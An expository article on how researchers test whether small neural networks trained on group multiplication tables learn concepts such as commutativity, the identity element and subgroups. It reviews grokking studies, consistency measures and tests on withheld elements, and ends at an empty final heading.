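# Testing whether a neural network has learned an algebraic concept

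## Groups, the prediction task and what counts as learning a concept

A group is a collection of elements together with a rule for combining any two of them, such as adding hours on a clock or carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another. Researchers often train small neural networks to predict the results of these combinations, called products. The task suits this research because a finite group has a finite list of products, all of them known, and algebra has exact concepts for describing the list. For example, order does not matter in some groups, one element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and some elements form a smaller group among themselves. The training data contain only products, so researchers ask whether a network trained on them learns the concepts anyway, and how anyone could tell.

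Correct answers alone do not show that a network has learned an algebraic concept. A group with 100 elements has 10,000 products, and a file that lists them all scores 100% on any test made of products but contains no concept. Its entries for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 agree, but they are stored separately, so an error in one would not affect the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same distinction using tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. A program could predict every next board from a table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

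### Two small groups

A group is a set with an operation, here written ⋆, that combines any two elements g and h into an element g⋆h of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that (g⋆h)⋆k = g⋆(h⋆k). The set must contain an identity element e such that e⋆g = g⋆e = g for every element g. Every element must also have an inverse, which combines with it to give e.

Addition modulo 6 satisfies all of this. Its elements are the numbers 0 to 5, and sums wrap round after 5, so 4 + 5 = 3. The two elements being combined are called operands. In the table below, the row gives the first operand and the column gives the second.

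| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The identity element is 0, so its row and column repeat the headings. The table is also symmetric across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, because the group is commutative, meaning that g + h = h + g for all g and h. A commutative group is also called abelian.

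For a group without it, take three objects in a row and the six ways of rearranging them. Let e leave them alone. Let r move every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front, and let l move every object one place to the left, with the first going to the end. Finally, a swaps the objects in the first and second places, b those in the second and third, and c those in the first and third. Here g⋆h means "do g, then h". (Many textbooks use the opposite order, which flips the table across its diagonal and changes nothing else.)

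| ⋆ | e | r | l | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | e | r | l | a | b | c |
| **r** | r | l | e | b | c | a |
| **l** | l | e | r | c | a | b |
| **a** | a | c | b | e | l | r |
| **b** | b | a | c | r | e | l |
| **c** | c | b | a | l | r | e |

The identity row and column are the same as before, but the table is no longer symmetric. For example, a⋆b = l but b⋆a = r. The two orders still give the same result in 18 of the 36 cells, so even in this non-abelian group, a network that assumed order never matters would be right about half the time.

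A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation. Under addition modulo 6, the even numbers {0, 2, 4} are a subgroup, since the sum of any two is even, and {0, 3} is another. The set {0, 1, 2} is not a subgroup, because 1 + 2 = 3 falls outside it. Adding one fixed element to every member of a subgroup gives a coset. Starting from {0, 3}, adding 1 gives {1, 4}, adding 2 gives {2, 5}, and adding 3 gives {0, 3} again. The cosets of a subgroup divide the group into blocks of equal size that do not overlap. In this example, we can also add whole blocks. Any member of {1, 4} plus any member of {2, 5} is in {0, 3}, and the three blocks add exactly like the numbers modulo 3.

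The table of permutations shows the group's largest proper subgroup. The elements e, r and l fill the top left and bottom right quarters, and the swaps a, b and c fill the other two, so {e, r, l} is a subgroup and {a, b, c} is its only other coset. With the smaller subgroup {e, a}, putting r in front of the members gives the coset {r, b}, but putting r after them gives {r, c}. In a non-abelian group, we may therefore have to specify whether we mean left or right cosets.

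The groups in these two tables belong to larger families. The cyclic group Cₙ is addition modulo n. It has exactly one subgroup for each divisor of n, so C₁₀₀ has nine, while C₆₇ has only the identity on its own and the whole group, because 67 is prime. The symmetric group Sₙ consists of all n! permutations of n objects. Half of these, the even permutations, form the alternating subgroup. The dihedral group Dₙ consists of the n rotations and n reflections that leave a regular polygon with n sides looking the same, and the rotations form a subgroup. D₃₀ therefore has 60 elements, and some authors call it D₆₀. The group of permutations of three objects is both symmetric and dihedral, because if the objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, then e, r and l are its rotations and the swaps are its reflections.

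### Filling in the table

In the prediction task, a network receives two elements and names their product. Researchers train it on a random selection of cells from the multiplication table and test it on the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares filling in the missing cells to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

The task is harder than Sudoku in one respect, because a Sudoku player at least recognises the digits, while the network receives the elements as bare labels. Each element is usually given as a one-hot encoding, an input with one unit per element in which only the unit for the present element is on. Nothing in this encoding indicates that 4 comes after 3, or that a permutation swaps two objects, so the network can learn about an element only from the products in which it occurs. As Power and colleagues point out, this makes some tasks that look different identical for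 the network. For example, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the elements renamed.

Held-out cells do rule out the kind of lookup table that stores only the training data. Every group table is a Latin square, meaning that each element appears exactly once in each row and each column, but one can also build random Latin squares that obey no group law. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, trained networks on random squares with 97 symbols and on addition modulo 97 with its rows, columns and symbols scrambled. All 30 runs on scrambled addition eventually generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 1.000. The 24 runs on random squares fitted their training cells but scored below 0.0014 on the others, where guessing would give about 0.0103. A network can score below chance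 by predicting symbols it has seen in the same row or column, which are always wrong for that cell. Gu and colleagues also prove that, as random squares grow, no method, neural or otherwise, that sees a fixed fraction of the cells can keep reaching any fixed accuracy on the rest.

A network that correctly fills in the held-out cells of a group table has captured some regularity of the operation. This does not show which regularity it has captured, or whether that regularity has anything to do with commutativity, identities or subgroups as mathematicians understand them.

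### Grokking

Networks often learn this regularity late. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table of division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They called this delayed jump from memorising the training examples to answering held-out ones correctly "grokking". Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, divide the process into memorisation, a plateau and generalisation, and review several rival explanations of what happens on the plateau, most of which face contrary evidence. One popular candidate is weight decay, which steadily pulls the network's weights towards zero during training. Weight decay helps a great deal but is not necessary. The million-step run used none, Hwang and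 Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, obtained perfect test accuracy on modular addition without it, and the model analysed in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also generalises late without it. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their training budget of 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the cells in the training set.

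The delay is useful for finding concepts because it provides two versions of one network. Both are perfect on the training data, but only the later one can handle new cells, so a concept that matters for generalisation ought to distinguish them. A jump in accuracy can hide a gradual change in the network, though, because accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking continuous quantities such as the loss (the penalty that training reduces) alongside accuracy.

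### Looking for mathematics that nobody asked for

*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find the concepts themselves. Most work that applies AI to mathematics builds a system to answer a fixed question, whereas mathematicians often arrive at results they weren't looking for and value the structures they discover along the way. Kvinge and colleagues therefore ask whether a model trained on a single task might already contain such structures for a researcher to extract.

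Earlier work gave some reason for optimism. Researchers who took apart networks trained on group operations had found substantial mathematics inside them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) recounts that, for modular addition, this included the group's irreducible representations, which are basic ways of writing its elements as matrices so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. But taking a network apart is slow, so Kvinge and colleagues wanted tests that detect a concept without first recovering the whole algorithm. Groups make a good trial because the concepts are known in advance, though they concede that this also sidesteps the main difficulty of the larger programme, which is knowing what to look for.

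The experiments used two types of network, a multilayer perceptron and a transformer. A multilayer perceptron passes its input through successive layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. For a group with |G| elements, the input is the one-hot encodings of the two operands side by side, which take 2|G| units, and the output has one unit per possible product. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. Here the sequence is the first operand, the second operand and an equals sign, and the network makes its prediction at the equals sign.

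The difference matters for commutativity. A perceptron's inputs for g⋆h and h⋆g share no active units (unless g = h), so any connection between them has to come from training. A transformer starts with the same vector for an element in either position, apart from the positional embedding, so it treats the two orders partly alike even before training.

The groups were these:

| Family | Groups | Number of elements |
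|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | C₆₄, C₆₇, C₁₀₀, C₂₅₆, C₂₅₇, C₅₀₈, C₅₁₂ | 64 to 512 |
| Symmetric | S₄, S₅, S₆ | 24, 120, 720 |
| Dihedral | D₃₀, D₅₀, D₆₀, D₁₂₀, D₂₄₀ | 60 to 480 |

Only the cyclic groups are abelian, so the tests for commutativity use only those groups. For the runs whose results they plot, Kvinge and colleagues trained on 80% of the table and tested on the remaining 20%. This split gives 8,000 training and 2,000 test products for C₁₀₀, 11,520 and 2,880 for S₅, and 2,880 and 720 for D₃₀. The transformers had four attention blocks and an internal width of 1,000, and the perceptrons had a depth of two and a width of 1,000. These networks are small by current standards but large for this task. A perceptron of this width on D₃₀ has 120,000 weights between its input and first hidden layer alone, for 2,880 training products, so its size does not force it to find a rule.

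Kvinge and colleagues look for concepts in three ways. During training, they track accuracy and loss on the cases a concept governs, such as products with the identity element, to see whether these differ from accuracy and loss on the other cases. They run out-of-distribution tests, which use cases that differ from the training data in a planned way, for instance by including an element absent from the training data. They also examine hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output, for structure that matches the concept.

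### What "it has learned commutativity" can mean

If one of these tests comes out positive, the conclusion that the network has learned commutativity could be any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that the network's answers satisfy the commutative law. If f(g, h) is the network's answer to g⋆h, then f(g, h) = f(h, g) for all or nearly all pairs. This claim concerns only inputs and outputs. The lookup table satisfies it, and so does a broken network that answers 0 to everything. Any network with perfect accuracy on an abelian group also satisfies it, because the correct answers to g⋆h and h⋆g are the same. Checking the law is therefore informative mainly while a network still makes mistakes, when it could give the same wrong answer to both or two different answers. Accuracy and consistency during training are direct evidence for or against this claim.

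A stronger claim is that the network uses the law to avoid work. Someone who understands commutativity and has worked out g⋆h does not need to work out h⋆g. For C₁₀₀, this reduces the number of products to work out from 10,000 to 5,050, one for each of the 4,950 mirrored pairs and 100 on the diagonal. Suppose a network memorised its 8,000 training products and applied only commutativity to the rest. For a held-out product with two different operands, the chance that the mirrored product was in the training set is about 80%, so the network would answer about that share of held-out questions correctly without any method for adding. The rule for the identity element would help much less because it covers only 199 of the 10,000 products.

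It is easier to show that a law *could* reduce the work a network has to do than to show that the network uses it. Power and colleagues found that commutative operations, in which the order of the operands doesn't matter, tend to need less training data than similar operations in which it does. They suspected that this was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer can easily learn to ignore position. In the extreme case, a network that adds the vectors of its two operands, taken from a shared list, is commutative by design from the first step of training, so it has not learned the law.

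Hwang and Park added a training penalty for breaking commutativity and associativity. Without weight decay, this cut the time to perfect test accuracy by up to two orders of magnitude. Imposing the laws can therefore speed up generalisation, but this doesn't show that a network trained without the penalty comes to rely on them. In ordinary training, Hwang and Park find that violations of the two laws fall as test accuracy rises, and they take this to mean that acquiring the laws drives generalisation. But violations would fall in any network that was getting better at addition, since correct answers break neither law. Timing gives somewhat better evidence if the network's answers to mirrored questions, such as a + b and b + a, come to agree before its answers to other questions with the same correct answer do. Out-of-distribution tests give the most direct evidence, because a rule about order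 applies even to an element left out of the training data, for which the network has no memorised products.

Finally, the sentence may mean that the network's internal states reflect the law and drive the answer. The second condition is easy to forget. Under Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a language system represents something only if its activations carry the information and it uses that information to perform its task. Li and colleagues describe a network that meets only the first condition. One part of its hidden layer contains a perfect model of the situation, but the later layers read only the other part, which has no such model. An investigator would find the model and learn nothing about how the network arrives at its output. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains, arguing that information in one area cannot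 affect behaviour if it never reaches the others.

Li and colleagues also require that the structure not be a trivial consequence of the input or the output, and here it could be either. A perceptron's input already identifies both operands, so whether both belong to a certain subgroup is easy to read off before the network has computed anything. In an abelian group, g⋆h and h⋆g are equal, so activations close to the output will be alike for both orders in any network that answers correctly.

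The third approach of Kvinge and colleagues, the search for structure in hidden activations, addresses the part of this claim about information. They examine the activations without changing them. Showing that the network's answer depends on the information they find requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which one replaces part of the network's activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes to match.

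## Accuracy during training on the cases a concept governs

If a network learns a concept during training, its accuracy on the cases the concept governs should change at about the same time. For example, a network that learned what the identity element does might suddenly answer every question of the form e⋆g or g⋆e correctly while still failing most others. Kvinge and colleagues looked for such changes. They took the idea from research on language models, where sudden changes in the loss had sometimes signaled a new ability.

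### Sudden changes in language models

The best-known example is the ability to continue patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training to study induction heads, which are attention components that complete repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues measured how much each model benefited from earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this benefit appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump.

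Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for large models mainly correlational, and correlation alone doesn't show that the formation of induction heads produced the ability. Removing an induction head from a finished model doesn't show this either. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it shows only that the finished model needs the head. Changing the course of training is more informative. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in a way that shifted the bump, the heads and the ability shifted with it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms the link in a minimal task, where 19 quantities describe the whole network. Three of them grow large during training and together make up an induction head. Training only those three gave very similar dynamics, with the head emerging slightly sooner.

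Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similar sequence in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in words hidden from a sentence. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the fall began, some attention heads came to specialise in grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones. To date such changes, Chen and colleagues look for the sharpest upward bend in a curve f, using measurements Δ steps apart:

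break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula can date a change but can't show that it was sudden, because every curve has a sharpest bend. Chen and colleagues therefore also added a training penalty on attention between grammatically related words, and the penalised models never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. Observation alone would have given a less clear answer, because the amount of grammatical attention did not correlate with ability across ordinary runs with different random starts.

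A network can also acquire abilities suddenly without a visible jump in its overall loss. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small logical tasks at once. The loss on each task fell abruptly, but at different times, so the average fell smoothly. The transition in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the median transition in a single task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier. Minniti and colleagues also warn that a sudden improvement on one task could come from a single new computation or from several partial ones, and that the loss curve alone doesn't show which.

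Average loss can hide whether a network has learned a concept such as the identity element. On C₁₀₀, a network that gives all 100 answers equal probability has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.61. If it then learned to answer only the questions involving the identity, its average loss would still be about 4.51, because these questions make up 2% of the table. Researchers therefore have to track these questions separately, just as *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tracks a transformer's algebraic skills one by one.

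### Finding the cases without naming them first

Tracking a subset of examples requires choosing it first. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead group examples whose losses change at the same time, then look for what the examples have in common.

One study used the addition of two three-digit numbers by a small transformer as a test case. It recorded the loss on each of 5,000 output digits every 20 training steps and grouped the loss curves by shape. This separated the digits fairly well by position, such as thousands from hundreds, but it didn't separate digits that need a carry from those that don't. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51.4% of the digits involved one.

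One digit can depend on two skills. To predict a hundreds digit with a carry, the network must add the hundreds and also account for the tens, so the digit's loss curve mixes the effects of learning both. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to separate these effects by splitting each change in loss according to the direction in which the network's weights moved. At intervals during training, they find a direction along which the loss has especially high curvature, until they have 50. For each example and direction, they multiply the slope of the loss by the distance the weights moved, add a correction for curvature, and sum the results over training. This gives every example 50 partial loss curves, and they group the examples separately for each direction.

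With this method, the highest share of carries in any group rose to 97.3%. Some of the improvement may come from forming many more groups, since each is another chance to find one that is almost all carries. However, splitting the loss by individual weights gave a highest share of only 79.2%, so the choice of directions seems to matter.

A person still has to recognise what a cluster of examples has in common, and Kangaslahti and colleagues already knew to check for carries. On a group's multiplication table, the same method could show whether products with the identity separate from the rest, even if nobody singles them out beforehand. The method needs frequent snapshots and heavy computation, which are obstacles for large models but much less so for networks of this size.

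### Four measures for a group

Kvinge and colleagues chose their cases in advance. Let T be the set of test questions and f(g, h) the network's answer to g⋆h. Each of their four measures is the fraction of the cases considered that meet a condition. The last column gives the expected number of cases for C₁₀₀ when a random 20% of its multiplication table is in the test set.

| Measure | Cases considered | Condition | Cases for C₁₀₀ |
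|---|---|---|---|
| Identity accuracy | questions (g, h) in T with g = e or h = e | f(g, h) = g⋆h | 40 |
| Subgroup accuracy | questions (g, h) in T with g and h both in the subgroup H | f(g, h) = g⋆h | 500, if H is the even numbers |
| Symmetric consistency | pairs of questions (g, h) and (h, g), both in T, with g ≠ h | f(g, h) = f(h, g) | 198 |
| Equal-value consistency | pairs of different questions (g, h) and (k, m) with g⋆h = k⋆m | f(g, h) = f(k, m) | 770, without mirrored pairs |

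The two accuracies are compared with accuracy on the whole test set, and the two consistencies with each other. Neither consistency measure requires the answers to be right.

The published definition of symmetric consistency does not exclude questions such as 7 + 7, which are their own mirror images and so always count as consistent. The test set would contain about 20 of these, enough to raise a score from 0.10 to 0.18, so the table leaves them out. For equal-value consistency, Kvinge and colleagues draw the questions from the same mirrored pairs. Mirrored questions in an abelian group have equal values, so unless they are removed, they make up about a fifth of the cases in this score too, which would make the two scores look more alike than they are.

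### Identity and subgroup accuracy

In all their experiments, Kvinge and colleagues found that identity accuracy stayed close to overall accuracy, and they saw no point at which a rule for the identity seemed to appear. Subgroup accuracy also followed overall accuracy, across groups, subgroups, architectures and training settings. The networks showed no sign of mastering a small part of a group first and building up from there, as a person might.

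How much this result rules out depends on the number of test questions. About 40 of the 199 products in C₁₀₀ that involve the identity are in the test set. If a network answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about 15 percentage points for 40 questions and about 2 points for all 2,000 test questions. In a single run with 50% overall accuracy, 60% accuracy on the identity products could therefore easily be due to chance. A network that had mastered the identity would answer all 40 questions correctly while its overall accuracy was still low, which would be easy to detect. The result is therefore good evidence against a separate, fully reliable rule for the identity, but much weaker evidence against a small early advantage on identity products.

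The usual margin of error is unreliable with so few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it tends to be too small, and at 0% or 100% accuracy it is zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 91% to 100% for 40 correct answers out of 40, and from 0% to about 9% for none out of 40.

A larger test set would reduce the margin of error. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on only 40% of the table for S₅, which leaves 8,640 test products. About 143 of these involve the identity, compared with 48 under an 80/20 split, so the margin at 50% accuracy falls from 14 points to 8. However, the learning problem is harder because the network sees half as many products. Larger groups also provide more test products that involve the identity. C₅₁₂ has about 205 with an 80/20 split.

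More questions would not help if the concept doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose a network on C₁₀₀ has learned only which sums are even and which are odd, much as some networks learn cosets before they learn the full group. It can narrow every answer to 50 candidates, and guessing among them makes it right 2% of the time, whether it adds two even numbers, two odd numbers or one of each. Subgroup accuracy for the even numbers would then equal overall accuracy, even though the network had learned exactly the division that this subgroup creates. Identity accuracy has a related weakness, because a network that handles all sums by one general method doesn't need a separate rule for 0.

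Kvinge and colleagues expect a network to learn a property when it simplifies the solution in many cases, and they suggest this as a reason why networks might not learn the identity. Commutativity applies to the whole table, whereas the identity rule covers only 2|G| − 1 of the |G|² products. This fits the finding of Minniti and colleagues that networks learn frequent tasks first. But their account also includes difficulty, and copying one operand is very easy. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain why no rule for the identity appeared.

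### When accuracy and loss disagree

Accuracy depends only on whether the network's most probable answer is correct, while the loss depends on the probability it gives the correct answer. Suppose that probability rises from 1% to 30% on one question while a wrong answer stays at 35%. The loss falls from 4.61 to 1.20, but accuracy stays at zero. If the correct answer then rises to 36%, it overtakes the wrong one and accuracy jumps to one, although the loss falls only to 1.02. When this happens on many similar questions at about the same time, the network seems to learn suddenly even though it has improved steadily.

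Loss can also be high when accuracy is high, because a few confident mistakes can raise the average loss a lot. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01%, its loss on that question is 9.2, twice what it would be if it gave 100 answers equal probability. A network that is right and certain on 90% of questions and makes this mistake on the rest has an average loss of 0.92, about the same as one that gives every correct answer a probability of 40%.

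A jump that appears in both accuracy and loss is more convincing. Earlier work had traced many sudden improvements in language models to all-or-nothing scoring, so Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis of BERT with continuous measures and found that the transitions remained. For the identity element, loss also uses more information from each of the 40 questions, and it could show the network improving before any top answer changed.

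### Agreement between mirrored questions

The results for commutativity were more encouraging. Kvinge and colleagues plot both consistency scores for five transformers trained on C₁₀₀. Both scores are high for the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fall, with equal-value consistency falling much further. As accuracy approaches 100%, both rise to near 1, symmetric consistency faster than equal-value consistency. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the networks may use one mechanism to match g⋆h with h⋆g and another to match other questions with equal answers, and that one could interpret the first as a concept of commutativity.

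The scores are high at the start because the networks tend to give the same answer to every question, so any two answers agree, and not because of commutativity. Other kinds of network also begin this way. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks first learn to reproduce the overall frequencies of the answers while ignoring the input. In a group table, every answer is equally frequent, so a slight excess of one answer in the training sample could be enough to make it the network's top answer to every question. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a comparable phase in which transformers that produce sequences tend to repeat one symbol. On C₁₀₀, a network in this phase has an accuracy of about 1% and a loss near 4.61, so the phase is easy to recognise and exclude.

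After that, one needs to know how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose a network answers a share α of questions correctly, its errors on the two orders are independent, and its wrong answers are evenly spread over the other |G| − 1 elements. Both answers are right with probability α². Both are wrong with probability (1 − α)², and two wrong answers match with probability 1/(|G| − 1). The expected consistency is therefore

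α² + (1 − α)²/(|G| − 1)

For C₁₀₀, the symmetric consistency expected by chance is 0.018 at 10% accuracy, 0.253 at 50% and 0.810 at 90%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to compare two language models on multiple-choice questions. It then rescales the score as (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A symmetric consistency of 0.70 at 50% accuracy would become about 0.60. The rescaled score is undefined at 100% accuracy, because the expected value is 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that a related measure is also undefined when there are no errors to compare.

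The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because mirrored questions contain the same two operands. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on half of the mirrored pairs and 10% accurate on the other half, perhaps because it has learned some elements better than others. Its overall accuracy is 50%, but its expected consistency is about 0.41 instead of 0.25, even if it has no concept of commutativity. Equal-value consistency doesn't correct for this, because questions such as 3 + 5 and 60 + 48 have the same answer but different operands. It does correct for errors that depend on the answer, such as a tendency to give 9 whenever the answer is 8.

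Looking only at pairs where both answers are wrong avoids much of the difficulty. At 50% accuracy with independent errors, about 50 of the 198 mirrored pairs would be wrong in both orders. If the errors were spread evenly over the possible wrong answers, the two answers would match in only one in 99 of these pairs. Ten matches would be hard to explain by some elements being easier than others.

The architecture may also cause some of the agreement, since a transformer treats the two orders partly alike even before training. A non-abelian group would be a useful control. In S₅, only 840 of the 14,400 ordered pairs commute, and a 20% test set would contain about 270 mirrored pairs for which order matters. If a model gives the same answer for both orders of such a pair, at least one answer is wrong. If transformers still gave matching answers unusually often, the agreement on C₁₀₀ would be partly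 due to the architecture.

Symmetric consistency also leaves out most of the test set. It covers only the 198 pairs for which the network has memorised neither order. About 1,584 of the 2,000 test questions for C₁₀₀ have their mirror image in the training set, so a network could answer them by recalling a memorised product and swapping the operands. It would therefore make sense to compare accuracy on these 1,584 questions with accuracy on the 396 questions in the 198 pairs. A network that relied only on memory and commutativity would do very well on the larger set and poorly on the smaller one.

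### Changing the operation instead of watching the network

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, change the properties of the operation and measure how this affects learning. Groups are too restrictive for this, because every group is associative and has an identity element. Notsawo and colleagues therefore use algebras, whose elements can be added as well as multiplied, with multiplication distributing over addition.

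In the main experiments by Notsawo and colleagues, each element is a pair of numbers modulo 7, so there are 49 elements and 2,401 products. One example is multiplication of complex numbers a + bi, with a and b taken modulo 7. Eight numbers determine the multiplication rule, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible rules. They sorted the rules by their properties, drew ten from each nonempty category, and trained networks on between 20% and 90% of the products. They recorded when test accuracy first reached about 99%.

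| Associative | Commutative | Has an identity | Rules, as published | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 996 | slower |
| yes | yes | no | 1,741 | fastest |
| yes | no | no | 96 | second |
| no | yes | no | 114,912 | slower |
| no | no | no | 5,647,056 | slower |

The three slower categories were almost indistinguishable. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that associativity helps most when there is no identity element. They explain this by arguing that a network generalises when it finds a way to represent elements as matrices that multiply correctly. An identity element constrains these matrices further, which removes some easy solutions. Commutativity leaves fewer equations for the matrices to satisfy, because it makes some of them redundant.

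The published counts cast doubt on the part about the identity. An identity element must be one of the 48 nonzero elements. Once it is fixed, the only remaining choice is the square of one other element, which has 49 possible values. This gives 48 × 49 = 2,352 rules with an identity, all of them associative and commutative, but the study counts only 996. At least 1,356 of the 1,741 rules in the fastest category must therefore have an identity. If the ten sampled rules came from the category as counted, most of them probably had one too, and the difference in speed needs another explanation.

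The 96 rules in the second-fastest category are all of one simple kind, which multiplies one operand by a number that depends only on the other. There are 48 ways to choose this number and two choices of operand to multiply, which gives all 96. Networks may learn these rules quickly because they are simple, whether or not associativity makes any difference. Notsawo and colleagues also found that changing a single entry in the rule for complex numbers could greatly shorten or lengthen the delay before generalisation, so ten rules are a small sample of a varied category.

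The comparison between the last two categories avoids both problems, since neither contains a rule that is associative or has an identity. In that comparison, commutativity barely affected the speed of learning. The advantage that Power and colleagues found for commutative operations came from transformers, whereas Notsawo and colleagues present mainly results from perceptrons, which cannot ignore the order of the operands as easily.

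## Tests on elements the network never saw

A person who has never added two particular large numbers still knows that their order doesn't affect the sum. Kvinge and colleagues test networks for this kind of knowledge by leaving an element g′ out of the training questions and then asking about it.

To test commutativity, they remove every product in which g′ is an operand, train the network on the rest, and measure how often it gives the same output for g′⋆g and g⋆g′. They call this out-of-distribution symmetric consistency. For C₁₀₀, the removed products are 99 mirrored pairs and g′⋆g′. To test the identity element, they withhold several elements g′₁, …, g′ₜ and measure out-of-distribution identity accuracy, the share of the products g′ⱼ⋆e and e⋆g′ⱼ for which the network outputs g′ⱼ.

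For five transformers trained on C₁₀₀, agreement on the withheld element starts high and then falls, as it does on ordinary test questions. Agreement recovers only on the ordinary questions, but on the withheld element it stays above 1/|G|, or 1%, the rate Kvinge and colleagues expect from independent guesses. They count this as a sign of commutativity, though a weak one on its own. None of their networks reliably gave the right answer on the identity test.

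Both results are less informative than they look. Most networks would fail this identity test even if they had learned the rule for the identity perfectly, and a network can give the same answer for both orders of a pair far more than 1% of the time without having learned commutativity.

### Why the identity test is almost impossible to pass

A training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it leads from. With one-hot inputs, the unit for a withheld element is always off, so the weights leading from it get no gradient. They keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. The same is true of the element's input embedding in a transformer, if the output layer has its own weights.

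Suppose a network on C₁₀₀ has learned to return the other operand whenever one operand is 0. For an element it has seen, such as 12, training has built a path from the input unit for 12 to the output unit for 12. If 37 never occurred as an operand, training has built no such path for 37. Researchers call both units "37", but nothing in the network or its training data links them. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) compares this to translating 100,000 French words into 100,000 English ones, where no French word is naturally the same item as an English word. For a standard fully connected network, copying is likewise one of many possible one-to-one mappings.

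This puts a limit on the average score of any network with separate input and output weights. The starting weights of the withheld elements are independent random draws from one distribution, and training on the other elements doesn't depend on them. Exchanging the input weights of g′₁ and g′₂ would therefore give an equally likely network. It follows that the answer to g′ⱼ⋆e has the same probability distribution for every j. Let p(c) be the probability, over random starts, that this answer is c. The network answers g′ⱼ⋆e correctly with probability p(g′ⱼ), so its expected accuracy on the t questions is

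[p(g′₁) + p(g′₂) + … + p(g′ₜ)]/t ≤ 1/t

The inequality holds because the probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than 1. The same argument applies to e⋆g′ⱼ. With five withheld elements, expected accuracy is at most 20%, and with twenty it is at most 5%, whatever the network has learned about the group. These limits apply to the average over many runs, so a single run can score higher by luck.

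A network could reach the limit without any concept of the identity, for example by answering g′₁ whenever an operand is unfamiliar. With only one withheld element, the limit is 100%, but reaching it would still be weak evidence that the network had learned the concept. Every other answer in the identity's row already belongs to another element, so the network could find g′ by elimination.

Actual scores may be far below 1/t. Kvinge and colleagues describe the withheld elements as absent from the training set. If that includes the answers, the network learns not to give these elements, because they are wrong for every training question. If they are absent only as operands, the output side can still learn them normally. For example, a single withheld element of C₁₀₀ other than 0 is the answer to 98 products of other elements.

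The failure therefore doesn't show whether the network has learned the identity rule. Accuracy on ordinary identity products rose no faster than accuracy on other products, which is still better evidence against a separate rule.

The limit doesn't apply if a network uses the same vector for an element at the input and at the output, as many transformers do. Such a network compares its final hidden vector with every element's vector and answers with the best match. Swapping the vectors of two withheld elements also swaps them at the output, so the argument shows only that each has the same chance of a correct answer, which could be 100%. For example, a network that copied the first operand's vector to the output whenever the second operand was e would be right about almost any new element. The perceptrons of Kvinge and colleagues have separate input and output weights, so the limit applies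 to them.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

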